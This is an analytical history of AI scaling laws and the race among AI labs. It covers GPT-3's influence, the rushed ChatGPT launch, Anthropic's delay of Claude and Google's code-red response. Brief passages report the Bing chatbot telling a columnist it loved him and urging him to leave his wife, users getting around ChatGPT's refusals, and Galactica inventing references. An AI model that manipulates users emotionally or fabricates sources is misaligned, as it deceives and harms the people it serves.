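Ten times more parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which makes it 16 percent lower. Doubling the parameters lowers it by only 5 percent, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. That sounds like a terrible bargain, but modest changes in the loss are large changes in the quality of the predictions:

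| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2's size) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 1.60 | 20% |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, and they assume unlimited text, which GPT-3 did not have. The exact numbers also depend on how the researchers split text into tokens.

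Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the loss followed their formulas, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason unclear. They also acknowledged that the formulas had to fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They guessed that this would happen at or before about a trillion parameters, but said the guess could be off by a factor of ten either way.

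OpenAI was right that scaling worked, but some of its advice on how to scale turned out to be wrong. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be five times as large but trained on only about twice as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, a competitor, found that smaller models trained on much more text did better with the same compute. By one later estimate, following DeepMind's recipe would have cut the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third.

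### Why a predictable return became a spending decision

Before scaling laws, researchers usually improved a model by inventing a better design. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) complained that such advances often depend on "unreliable epiphany". They proposed more data and computing as a lower-risk alternative, because researchers could forecast the improvement and estimate its cost.

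A company considering a $12 million training run could first train three small models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute, for about $1.3 million in total. If the losses fall on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, the company can extend the line to estimate the big model's loss before paying to train it. Managers can approve such a purchase much more easily than a search for a new idea. OpenAI later did this on a larger scale, reporting in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with far less compute, in some cases 10,000 times less.

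Kaplan and colleagues could forecast a model's loss, but they said that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They suspected that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3 provided much of the missing evidence. After May 2020, any company that had read both papers knew roughly how far the loss would fall and had seen the abilities that came with it, so the decision to build a larger model had come to depend mostly on budget.

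### How quickly others built a GPT-3

The most careful study of what happened next is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. He used published papers and correspondence with researchers to study nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required at least 10²³ calculations in training and a design and purpose similar to GPT-3's. The other two were clearly weaker, but he thought they were instructive. Most of his figures are estimates, and he gives 90 percent confidence intervals for the important ones.

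He found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Outside researchers couldn't download the parameters of an equally good model until 23 months after GPT-3, when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, and even then they had to apply for access.

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but didn't publish it for another year. Naver, a South Korean internet company, was the first after OpenAI to publicly announce a model on GPT-3's scale, in May 2021. OpenAI's lead therefore looked longer to outsiders than it was.

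Cost explains much of the wait for an open copy. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90 percent interval: $5 million to $33 million), and that all the project's computing, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). Two years later, Meta spent perhaps $6 million in total on OPT-175B, less than OpenAI mostly because chips had improved. OPT-175B had a core team of 11 people, compared with about 25 for GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to copy GPT-3, only reached 20 billion parameters, using computing that a cloud company donated. Cottier was 85 percent confident that, in the first two years, nobody had publicly built a GPT-3-like model without the involvement of a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million.

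Google and DeepMind had enough money to build large language models, and Rethink Priorities concluded that they also had the chips, data and engineers. The two companies seemed not to know how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. OpenAI had supplied that knowledge, which weakens its defenders' case.

### How far GPT-3 moved others forward

Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He gave the same figure for how long anyone else would have taken to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had published neither. He based the second estimate on the first, so it isn't independent evidence.

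He started by asking when people in the field would have expected a model that used as much compute as GPT-3, and he combined three answers:

- Extending the average trend in training compute gave June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. He gave this a weight of 30 percent, since the most expensive models always run ahead of the average.
- Allowing for models that run about ten times above the average gave July 2020, only two months after GPT-3. This got 50 percent.
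- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This got 20 percent.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. He then cut this to six months, partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising.

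The estimate is fragile. Cottier gave half the weight to an answer he got by reading a graph by eye, and his three answers run from two months to more than two years. He also said he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning, which is the most important thing to know. Six months is a reasonable central guess, but it would be overconfident to claim that the true figure was one month or 18.

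Information about GPT-3 reached other laboratories in several ways, and Cottier could not tell how much each had contributed. One way was the GPT-3 paper, which described the model's design and training settings. Cottier estimated that knowing the settings saved a laboratory copying the model about 8 percent of the computing cost. OpenAI kept its code, its data and the trained model to itself. He estimated that releasing the code would have let EleutherAI finish its model about two months sooner, but Meta only about two weeks sooner. For a large company, then, the technical details mattered less than the evidence that scaling worked.

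OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post, and for about six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak. That peak came in the week of 19 July, after people with early access to the model had shared examples on Twitter of it writing working software. Cottier ranked publicity as the most important factor that sped up the other projects. That is plausible, but the publicity probably did more to persuade the executives who controlled budgets at Google than to inform its researchers, who could find the paper without Twitter.

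Knowledge also spread when researchers changed employers. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety team for DeepMind in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that he brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for larger language models and circulated it at DeepMind. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

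How quickly DeepMind built Gopher is therefore a poor measure of the effect of publishing GPT-3, because DeepMind had started before OpenAI published anything about it. DeepMind would still have had Irving and his memo if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, but not if OpenAI had never existed, at least not in that form. OpenAI's existence probably sped up AI development by more than the six months Cottier attributes to GPT-3, but nobody has estimated that effect with comparable care.

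### How close the others were

OpenAI was not alone in discovering that scale works. Google had invented the transformer in 2017, and in December of that year Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published scaling results for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained models on larger and larger portions of the same data, using the equivalent of about 50 years of computing time on one graphics chip. In all four areas the error fell along a power law, the same kind of curve that Kaplan and colleagues later fitted. Better model designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper.

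Kaplan and colleagues cited the Baidu work as perhaps the closest to their own. Dario Amodei, who guided the scaling-law research at OpenAI, had himself joined Baidu in November 2014. There he saw "very smooth trends" in speech recognition as models grew, and he told Big Technology that they had made a big impression on him.

Other companies were also building larger models. Brown and colleagues listed the sequence themselves:

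| Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | OpenAI | 0.1 billion |
| BERT (2018) | Google | 0.3 billion |
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM (2019) | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| T5 (2019) | Google | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG (2020) | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion |

Between BERT in October 2018 and Turing-NLG in February 2020, the largest model grew about 57-fold, doubling roughly every 2.75 months. At that pace, another developer would have reached 175 billion parameters around November 2020, about six months after GPT-3. This crude estimate is consistent with Cottier's guess, but the date may be too early because each step costs far more than the last. Nvidia also based Megatron-LM closely on GPT-2, so the trend might have been slower without OpenAI.

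Parameter counts also understate how close Google was to OpenAI. Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, was a much smaller model than GPT-3, but training it took an estimated 1.1 × 10²³ calculations, about a third of GPT-3's total.

### Why richer companies did not go first

GPT-3's computing cost about $49 million in total, which any large technology company could have afforded. Baidu had given its AI laboratory a $100 million budget in 2014. Turc told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build something on GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but that she did not know whether it would have been a priority.

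The best explanation for GPT-3 seems to be that OpenAI made it a priority. According to Big Technology, OpenAI gave the project 50 to 60 percent of all its computing power. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and was building it a supercomputer with 10,000 chips. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a large experiment. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that this would work, but the company's leaders wanted to try.

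Google's computing was spread over many projects. In Hao's account, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged his staff after GPT-3 to pool their computing for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. At Facebook, the chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disliked OpenAI's approach and thought scaling alone would soon reach its limits, so researchers who wanted to build large language models had to scrape together chips themselves.

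In early 2020, the scaling laws predicted that larger models would have a lower loss, which had no commercial value by itself. A company with profitable products had little reason to commit half its computing to a larger model in the hope that it would also be useful, so its caution was not obviously foolish. OpenAI had more reason to take the risk because it wanted to build AGI and had few other products to protect.

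Hao concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, would have spent such sums on scaling before ChatGPT. That may be true of the later sums, but it is too strong for models of GPT-3's size. DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, by December 2020, and Google published PaLM, with 540 billion, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Both came after GPT-3, so they can't show what would have happened without it, but Irving's project at least was under way before the paper appeared. The evidence is consistent with somebody else building a similar model between a few months and about two years after GPT-3, probably with less conviction that it mattered.

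There is less evidence that GPT-3 made laboratories careless. DeepMind kept a better model private for a year, partly to limit misuse, and Google did not release PaLM. Turc said ethical concerns were the most important reason Google withheld its language models. In these years OpenAI seems to have sped up the technology and drawn in new developers without starting a rush to launch products.

### The argument for scaling early

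Some of the people who pushed hardest for GPT-3 cited safety as their reason. Amodei had first turned to language models because he wanted to train AI on human feedback, and he needed a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values", as he told Hao in 2019. But OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, and larger models could be more dangerous.

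According to Hao, Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. His reasoning matched Altman's 2015 argument for beating Google, but added that a careful laboratory could use its lead to make the technology safe. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, which they thought more scientific and predictable. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Amodei, though Hao gives them other motives: Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers.

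The argument has some logic, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. But it works only if getting ahead does not spur competitors to speed up, the laboratory uses its lead to work on safety, and the people with the know-how stay.

OpenAI did delay publishing GPT-3. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that it published seven months after training the model, about four months later than necessary, and that it waited partly to slow others down. A senior member of OpenAI later described those months as nerve-racking, because another laboratory might have published first. If Cottier's guesses are right, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of DeepMind when it finished training, but would have been about 20 months ahead if GPT-3 had not spurred DeepMind on, so publishing shortened its lead by almost a third.

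In June 2020, weeks after the paper, OpenAI used its lead to start selling a product, announcing that outside developers would be able to use GPT-3 through a paid online service. Amodei had run the project but did not decide when OpenAI released its models, and he told Big Technology that training a model does not give anyone that control. His group and OpenAI's leaders disagreed over releases and much else. Jack Clark, one of his allies, recalled spending half his working time trying to convince other people of his views.

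In December 2020, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind finished training Gopher and took the technical lead from OpenAI. Many of the people who had built that lead were also setting up a competitor. Amodei, Clark and several others left OpenAI that month to start Anthropic, and Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, also ended up there.

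## The decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022

For two years after GPT-3, most people who encountered OpenAI's language models did so through other developers' products. ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, was a free web page where anyone could type a question and read the answer. OpenAI had considered launching something similar in March 2023. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah in June 2026, it launched early because of rumours about Anthropic.

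In 2022 some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI had at one point considered releasing the assistant in March 2023, alongside its next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

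Kevin Roose had published an outline of this story in a New York Times column nine weeks after the launch. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces the column in full. In his version, an executive told staff in mid-November that they had two weeks to release a chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5". This confused people who had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which OpenAI planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots that let people try it. Some executives feared that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback to improve GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3 and launched it 13 days after the announcement.

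Roose's three sources spoke of rivals in general, while Reuters named Anthropic. Both reports rely on unnamed insiders, some of whom may be the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their sources were independent. Reuters also published just after OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to go public, when people on either side had reasons to play up the rivalry. But Roose's sources had described the deadline, the plan for early 2023 and the fear of rivals more than three years earlier, so the outline is probably right.

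### What OpenAI's staff said about the launch

On the record, OpenAI's staff gave a gentler account. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman and three colleagues. They described ChatGPT as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology that would gather public feedback. None of them mentioned a rival as a reason for releasing it. Schulman said they had been testing earlier versions with outside users for a few months. In his announcement on the day of the release, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release".

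These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A version of the chatbot already existed by November, so the two-week order was mainly about when to release it. Wanting feedback was a good reason to release it, but OpenAI could have gathered feedback just as well in January. The fear of coming second explains the hurry, and employees speaking for their company had little reason to mention that fear.

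A Forbes report from February 2023 is harder to reconcile with these accounts. It said that Altman and others had decided the previous autumn to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on specialised tools. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". They changed their minds in November, after the specialised tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had set off a burst of activity elsewhere in AI. In this version, the pressure came from excitement across the field. If OpenAI really had shelved the chatbot, the March launch was an option that some people were keeping open rather than a plan.

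The accounts also differ on how carefully OpenAI prepared. Jan Leike, who led the team that worked to make AI do what its users want, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did the same. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2023) that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. Both accounts could be true, since people may have tested the model without knowing when it would go public.

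The team did not see ChatGPT as a new kind of risk, because GPT-3.5, the family of models behind it, was already in use. Schulman said that "limited evaluations" had shown ChatGPT to be a bit more factual and safe than other models. OpenAI therefore probably would not have run many more tests on this model without the deadline, but the deadline may have denied people in safety roles a chance to object.

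The board apparently had no say either. Helen Toner, a member at the time of the launch, alleged on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, one of several complaints about Altman that Fortune (2024) listed. The bylaws Altman proposed in 2015 would have given the board a say over dangerous releases. OpenAI could reply that a slightly improved GPT-3.5 was not dangerous, which is fair given what anyone knew about the model. But leaving the board out also meant that it never discussed how a public launch might affect the competition.

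### How many months the launch gained

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its assistant that day, releasing ChatGPT brought the launch forward by about three and a half months, or four if it would have slipped to the end of March. The gap could have been longer if Forbes was right, since OpenAI might have spent more time on its specialised tools. But if another company had released a good chatbot in January, OpenAI would probably have hurried, making the gap shorter.

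The launch of ChatGPT did not in itself make any AI ability exist sooner. Leike said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year before the launch, and Schulman said that ChatGPT did not differ much from them on standard tests. If the launch sped up later models, it did so by prompting competitors to hurry their own products or investors to pay for larger models.

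Waiting until March would also have meant that the public's first experience of ChatGPT was with GPT-4, a much stronger model. OpenAI's defenders can count this in favour of the early launch, because the company's policy of "iterative deployment", or releasing successive models to the public, aims to let society adapt step by step. ChatGPT gave people three and a half months to get used to a weaker model first. However, competitors had the same three and a half months to react, so the early launch could have given society more warning of stronger AI but less time to prepare for it.

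The launch was itself part of a race, because OpenAI changed its schedule to get ahead of a company of roughly 50 people whose founders had left OpenAI less than two years earlier. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought the launch was a big step. According to Hao and Warzel, employees who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

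In December Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users, and Altman asked him to delete the tweet. Roose reported that Altman thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth and feared that too much hype would provoke regulators or inflate expectations of later models. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to launch before Anthropic but neither wanted nor expected to alarm the whole industry.

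### The chatbots that came before ChatGPT

The public had already had several chances in 2022 to try a large language model, including these:

| System | Developer | Open to the public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022, in the United States | It flopped |
| Character.AI | A start-up of the same name | September 2022 | It found an audience for role-play |
| Galactica | Meta | 15 November 2022 | Meta withdrew it after three days |
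| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | It had over 30 million users after two months |

Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, its own model the size of GPT-3, so a large model was not enough to make a chatbot popular. BlenderBot mostly made conversation, and users shared its stranger and more offensive remarks. Meta trained Galactica on scientific papers and presented it as a tool that could summarise research and write articles. Scientists soon found that it invented references and produced nonsense that sounded authoritative. Meta took it down on 17 November, about the time OpenAI's staff got the order to launch a chatbot in two weeks.

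Character.AI was a stronger competitor. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google had not released to the general public. But Character.AI offered chatbots that imitated celebrities and fictional characters, and a notice on the page warned users that everything the characters said was made up. This suited entertainment but gave people little reason to use the site for homework or office work.

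OpenAI's earlier models are the cleanest comparison for ChatGPT because the underlying technology was nearly the same. In January 2022 the company released InstructGPT, which it had trained in a similar way using RLHF. Developers could use it, but it never reached a mass audience. For ChatGPT, the team added example conversations to the training and slightly adjusted the process. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big effect. Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at working out what people meant, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

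ChatGPT was also free, could help with almost any kind of writing, and produced answers that people wanted to share. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. ChatGPT had been trained to refuse many harmful requests, which probably helped it avoid Galactica's fate, although users quickly found ways around the refusals. People may also have been more forgiving of a research demo from a small company they had barely heard of. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, observed that a single factual mistake by Google or Microsoft became a big issue because people expected their search engines to be right.

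These explanations all came after the fact. When asked in early 2023 why ChatGPT had spread, Leike said that OpenAI did not know. But if it spread because of its interface, its training on conversation and its price, then any company with a good language model could have done something similar, and the main question is when one would have.

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, ten times the highest bet for its first week. After two months it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to Roose's sources. Instagram had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million users. The better-known estimate of 100 million ChatGPT users by January came from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison thought the 30 million figure was much more reliable.

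Five million visits a day is about 150 million a month, or five per user if there were 30 million users and one and a half if there were 100 million. Both are possible, and the two user figures may count different things, but the growth was extraordinary either way.

### Claude, which Anthropic held back

Of the chatbots that existed in 2022, Anthropic's Claude could most plausibly have had the same effect. Sources disagree about when Anthropic had it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the first version's training to spring 2022, while Reuters gave early 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, the company finished Claude that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release, which would be around the end of August.

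Anthropic's own date deserves the most weight because the company published it within a year of the events. The dates may also refer to different stages, with a first version in the spring and a finished chatbot by late summer. If the spring date is right, Anthropic had a working Claude six to nine months before ChatGPT was released.

Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up AI progress and was careful about showing off advanced abilities. As an example, it cited its decision to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of Claude's safety and unsure that it wanted "to kind of kick off a race". Those reasons do not conflict, but they became more prominent in later accounts, after the delay had become part of Anthropic's reputation.

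Claude might have been a hit if Anthropic had released it in 2022. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had begun releasing the model because the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed, which implies that Claude had been well ahead of them the year before. Amodei also thinks Anthropic could have had ChatGPT's success, though he is probably biased toward his own product.

But success on that scale needed computing power as well as a good model. Altman put the cost of an average ChatGPT conversation at "single-digit cents". At five cents a conversation and one conversation per visit, five million visits a day would cost $250,000, or $1.75 million a week. Even OpenAI, which had Microsoft's backing, ran short of processing power and had frequent outages. A company of 50 people would probably have had to limit access. The evidence is thin, but a Claude launch in 2022 would plausibly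 have reached fewer people at first and alarmed many of the same companies.

In February 2026 Amodei said that holding Claude back had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market, but that "probably the world gained a few months", as NDTV reported. Whether the world did gain time depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had released Claude at the end of August 2022, the rush into chatbots might have begun three months earlier, in which case holding Claude back delayed the rush by about that long. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, no rumour of it would have alarmed Altman and the rush might not have begun until March 2023, so building Claude may have brought it forward by about three and a half months.

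Amodei has the first comparison in mind, and it is the right one for judging his decision not to release Claude. The second is better for judging the decision to build it. For judging OpenAI's part in the race, a third comparison, with a world without OpenAI, matters more. Anthropic's founders had learned to build such models at OpenAI, so without it there would probably have been no Anthropic in 2022 either, at least in anything like the same form.

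### The dispute over Anthropic's restraint

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner published "Decoding Intentions" with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through. A promise to be careful with AI, for example, is more believable when keeping or breaking it requires a sacrifice. Most of the paper is about governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that build language models.

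Imbrie and colleagues treated the delay of Claude as a signal with instalment costs, which the sender bears over time instead of all at once. Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it held the model back. They argued that this showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. OpenAI sent its own signal in March 2023 by publishing a system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked it, but Imbrie and colleagues thought the launch of ChatGPT had already overshadowed it.

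According to Futurism's summary of a New York Times report, Altman reprimanded Toner, a member of his own board, by email and said that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The board fired him in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner knew OpenAI from the inside, but her conflict with Altman is a reason to check the paper's comparison against other evidence.

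Critics had already questioned that comparison in 2023, when Anthropic first explained the delay. They argued that if OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude, keeping it off the market had done little to prevent a race. This was speculation at the time. One person who suggested that ChatGPT grew largely out of somebody at OpenAI seeing or hearing about a demonstration of Claude put the probability at only about 30 percent. Reuters' sources have since supported part of the idea, saying that rumours about Anthropic prompted the rushed launch. They did not say that anyone at OpenAI had seen Claude, and OpenAI was already working on its own chatbots before the rumours arrived.

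Anthropic's defenders replied that there are degrees of responsibility. Building nothing does the least to speed up a race. Building a model in complete secrecy does a little more, followed by building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating one publicly, and releasing one. By this reckoning Anthropic contributed to the race, but OpenAI contributed more by releasing ChatGPT. That seems right, though it also means that a lab can hold a model back and still be in the race.

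"Decoding Intentions" also leaves unsolved the practical problem that a signal works only if the other side receives it. Anthropic gave its public explanation in March 2023, four months too late to reassure OpenAI. In November 2022, OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot but either had not heard that Anthropic meant to hold it back or did not believe this.

Amodei told Perrigo that his choice resembled the prisoner's dilemma, but what happened in November 2022 does not quite fit. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. News about the other player's plans should therefore change nothing. But OpenAI seems to have been content to wait for GPT-4 until it heard about Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic waited until OpenAI had launched, and then released Claude on the same day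 as GPT-4.

If each company preferred to wait provided the other also waited, they were in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but each will chase a hare if he suspects the other is about to leave. A believable promise can be enough to keep both in place, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma such a promise would only make betrayal more tempting.

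Anthropic could have announced in October 2022 that it had a chatbot and would not release it before a certain date. Altman might then have kept to the March schedule, but every other company would also have learned from the announcement that such a chatbot was worth building. The announcement would have gained three or four months at most, because OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 anyway and Google already had LaMDA.

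## Google's response to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google had been building chatbots for almost three years. It introduced Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, and in April 2022 it published PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. DeepMind, a Google-owned lab that ran its own research, described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay that draws on a biography of Demis Hassabis. None of these was open to the general public.

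Google gave a few outsiders limited access to LaMDA. It invited the novelist Robin Sloan and several other authors to test a writing assistant that ran on it. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that some found it useful for research, such as listing "rabbit breeds and their magical qualities", but that the sentences it wrote were dull and full of clichés. Sloan said the technology raised his expectations and then disappointed him in "a thousand little ways". He thought Google was sincere about being careful.

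### Why Google held its chatbots back

The most useful explanation of Google's caution predates ChatGPT's success, so it was not a response to it. About four weeks before the launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that Google did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least at that stage. He did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way. He also admitted that the excitement over OpenAI's image generator was "a little bit annoying sometimes", since Google had developed much of the technology.

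After the launch, Google's leaders talked more about reputation. At a staff meeting in mid-December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that wrong information posed much more "reputational risk" to Google, which was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Dean accepted that chatbots met "a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022). Pichai gave a similar explanation in October 2025, saying that people would not yet have accepted such a product from Google, NDTV reported.

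Google may also have had a financial motive. It earns most of its revenue from search advertisements, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. Bouchard, who writes a blog about AI research, puts the search business at $175 billion a year and thinks Google feared undermining it. No Google executive seems to have given this reason, though embarrassment could explain that.

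In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Google co-founder Brin (2025) said that the company "for sure messed up". After publishing the transformer in 2017, he said, Google invested too little in computing power and was "too scared" to offer people chatbots because "chatbots say dumb things". Brin gave up his management role in 2019, so he followed much of this from the board, but he had little to gain from admitting the mistakes.

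Brin described two failures. Google did not release LaMDA because it feared embarrassment, and it had nothing better because it had underinvested. Only the fear had anything to do with caution, so Google before ChatGPT was not withholding a finished product to protect the world.

### The "code red" of December 2022

Google's leaders declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to a New York Times story summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Pichai had rearranged dozens of meetings to prioritise a response. Google had told its Research, Trust and Safety teams to concentrate on new prototypes and products ahead of a conference in May, so staff who looked for harm were now helping to release products. Google might also give limited numbers of users early prototypes that met lower trust and safety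 standards, with a warning that they could produce false or offensive statements.

According to Quartz, Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, then the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot, said the company was asking for "quality over speed, but fast". Counted from mid-December, the 100 days ended in late March, and Google opened its chatbot to the public on 21 March.

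The order went well beyond the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, every Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video) within months. One employee described the approach as "throwing spaghetti at the wall". Pichai was working on the features of individual products, as a product manager would. A spokesperson, however, said Google had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products, and that only those on relevant projects would spend extra time on AI. Some of the staff on those projects were pleased that they could now build products instead of being "just a research thing".

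Pichai also asked for help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company in 2019. They met executives to discuss AI strategy, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Brin then began working alongside the engineers. Pichai later said he could not imagine anything more motivating for staff than a founder "sweating out the details of the model", according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company*.

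ChatGPT may not be the only reason Brin returned. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), he had planned to spend his retirement studying physics in cafés until the pandemic closed them. In Fortune (2024) he said he came back because "the trajectory of AI is so exciting". ChatGPT explains why Pichai wanted the founders involved that winter, but Brin might have returned to Google's AI work anyway.

### Bard and the new Bing

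On 1 February 2023 OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription for $20 a month. Five days later Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Only "trusted testers" could use it at first, and Pichai promised to open it to the public "in the coming weeks" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

Google also had to consider Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which was about to unveil a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* describes Google as rushing to introduce Bard one day before Microsoft's event on 7 February. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

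Nadella was boasting, and he had a product to sell, but he was also welcoming the competitive pressure that OpenAI's critics complain about. OpenAI's technology had given Microsoft a reason to provoke Google, which was even more cautious. Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had little to lose from a chatbot that made mistakes and a lot to gain if Google had to offer one too.

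Soon after the new Bing launched, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The staged release did some good, since most people could not yet use the new Bing.

That week, Google's promotional demonstration of Bard included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had taken such a picture with another telescope in 2004. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply, and Huxiu puts the loss at more than $100 billion. Dean had warned about the danger to Google's reputation less than two months earlier.

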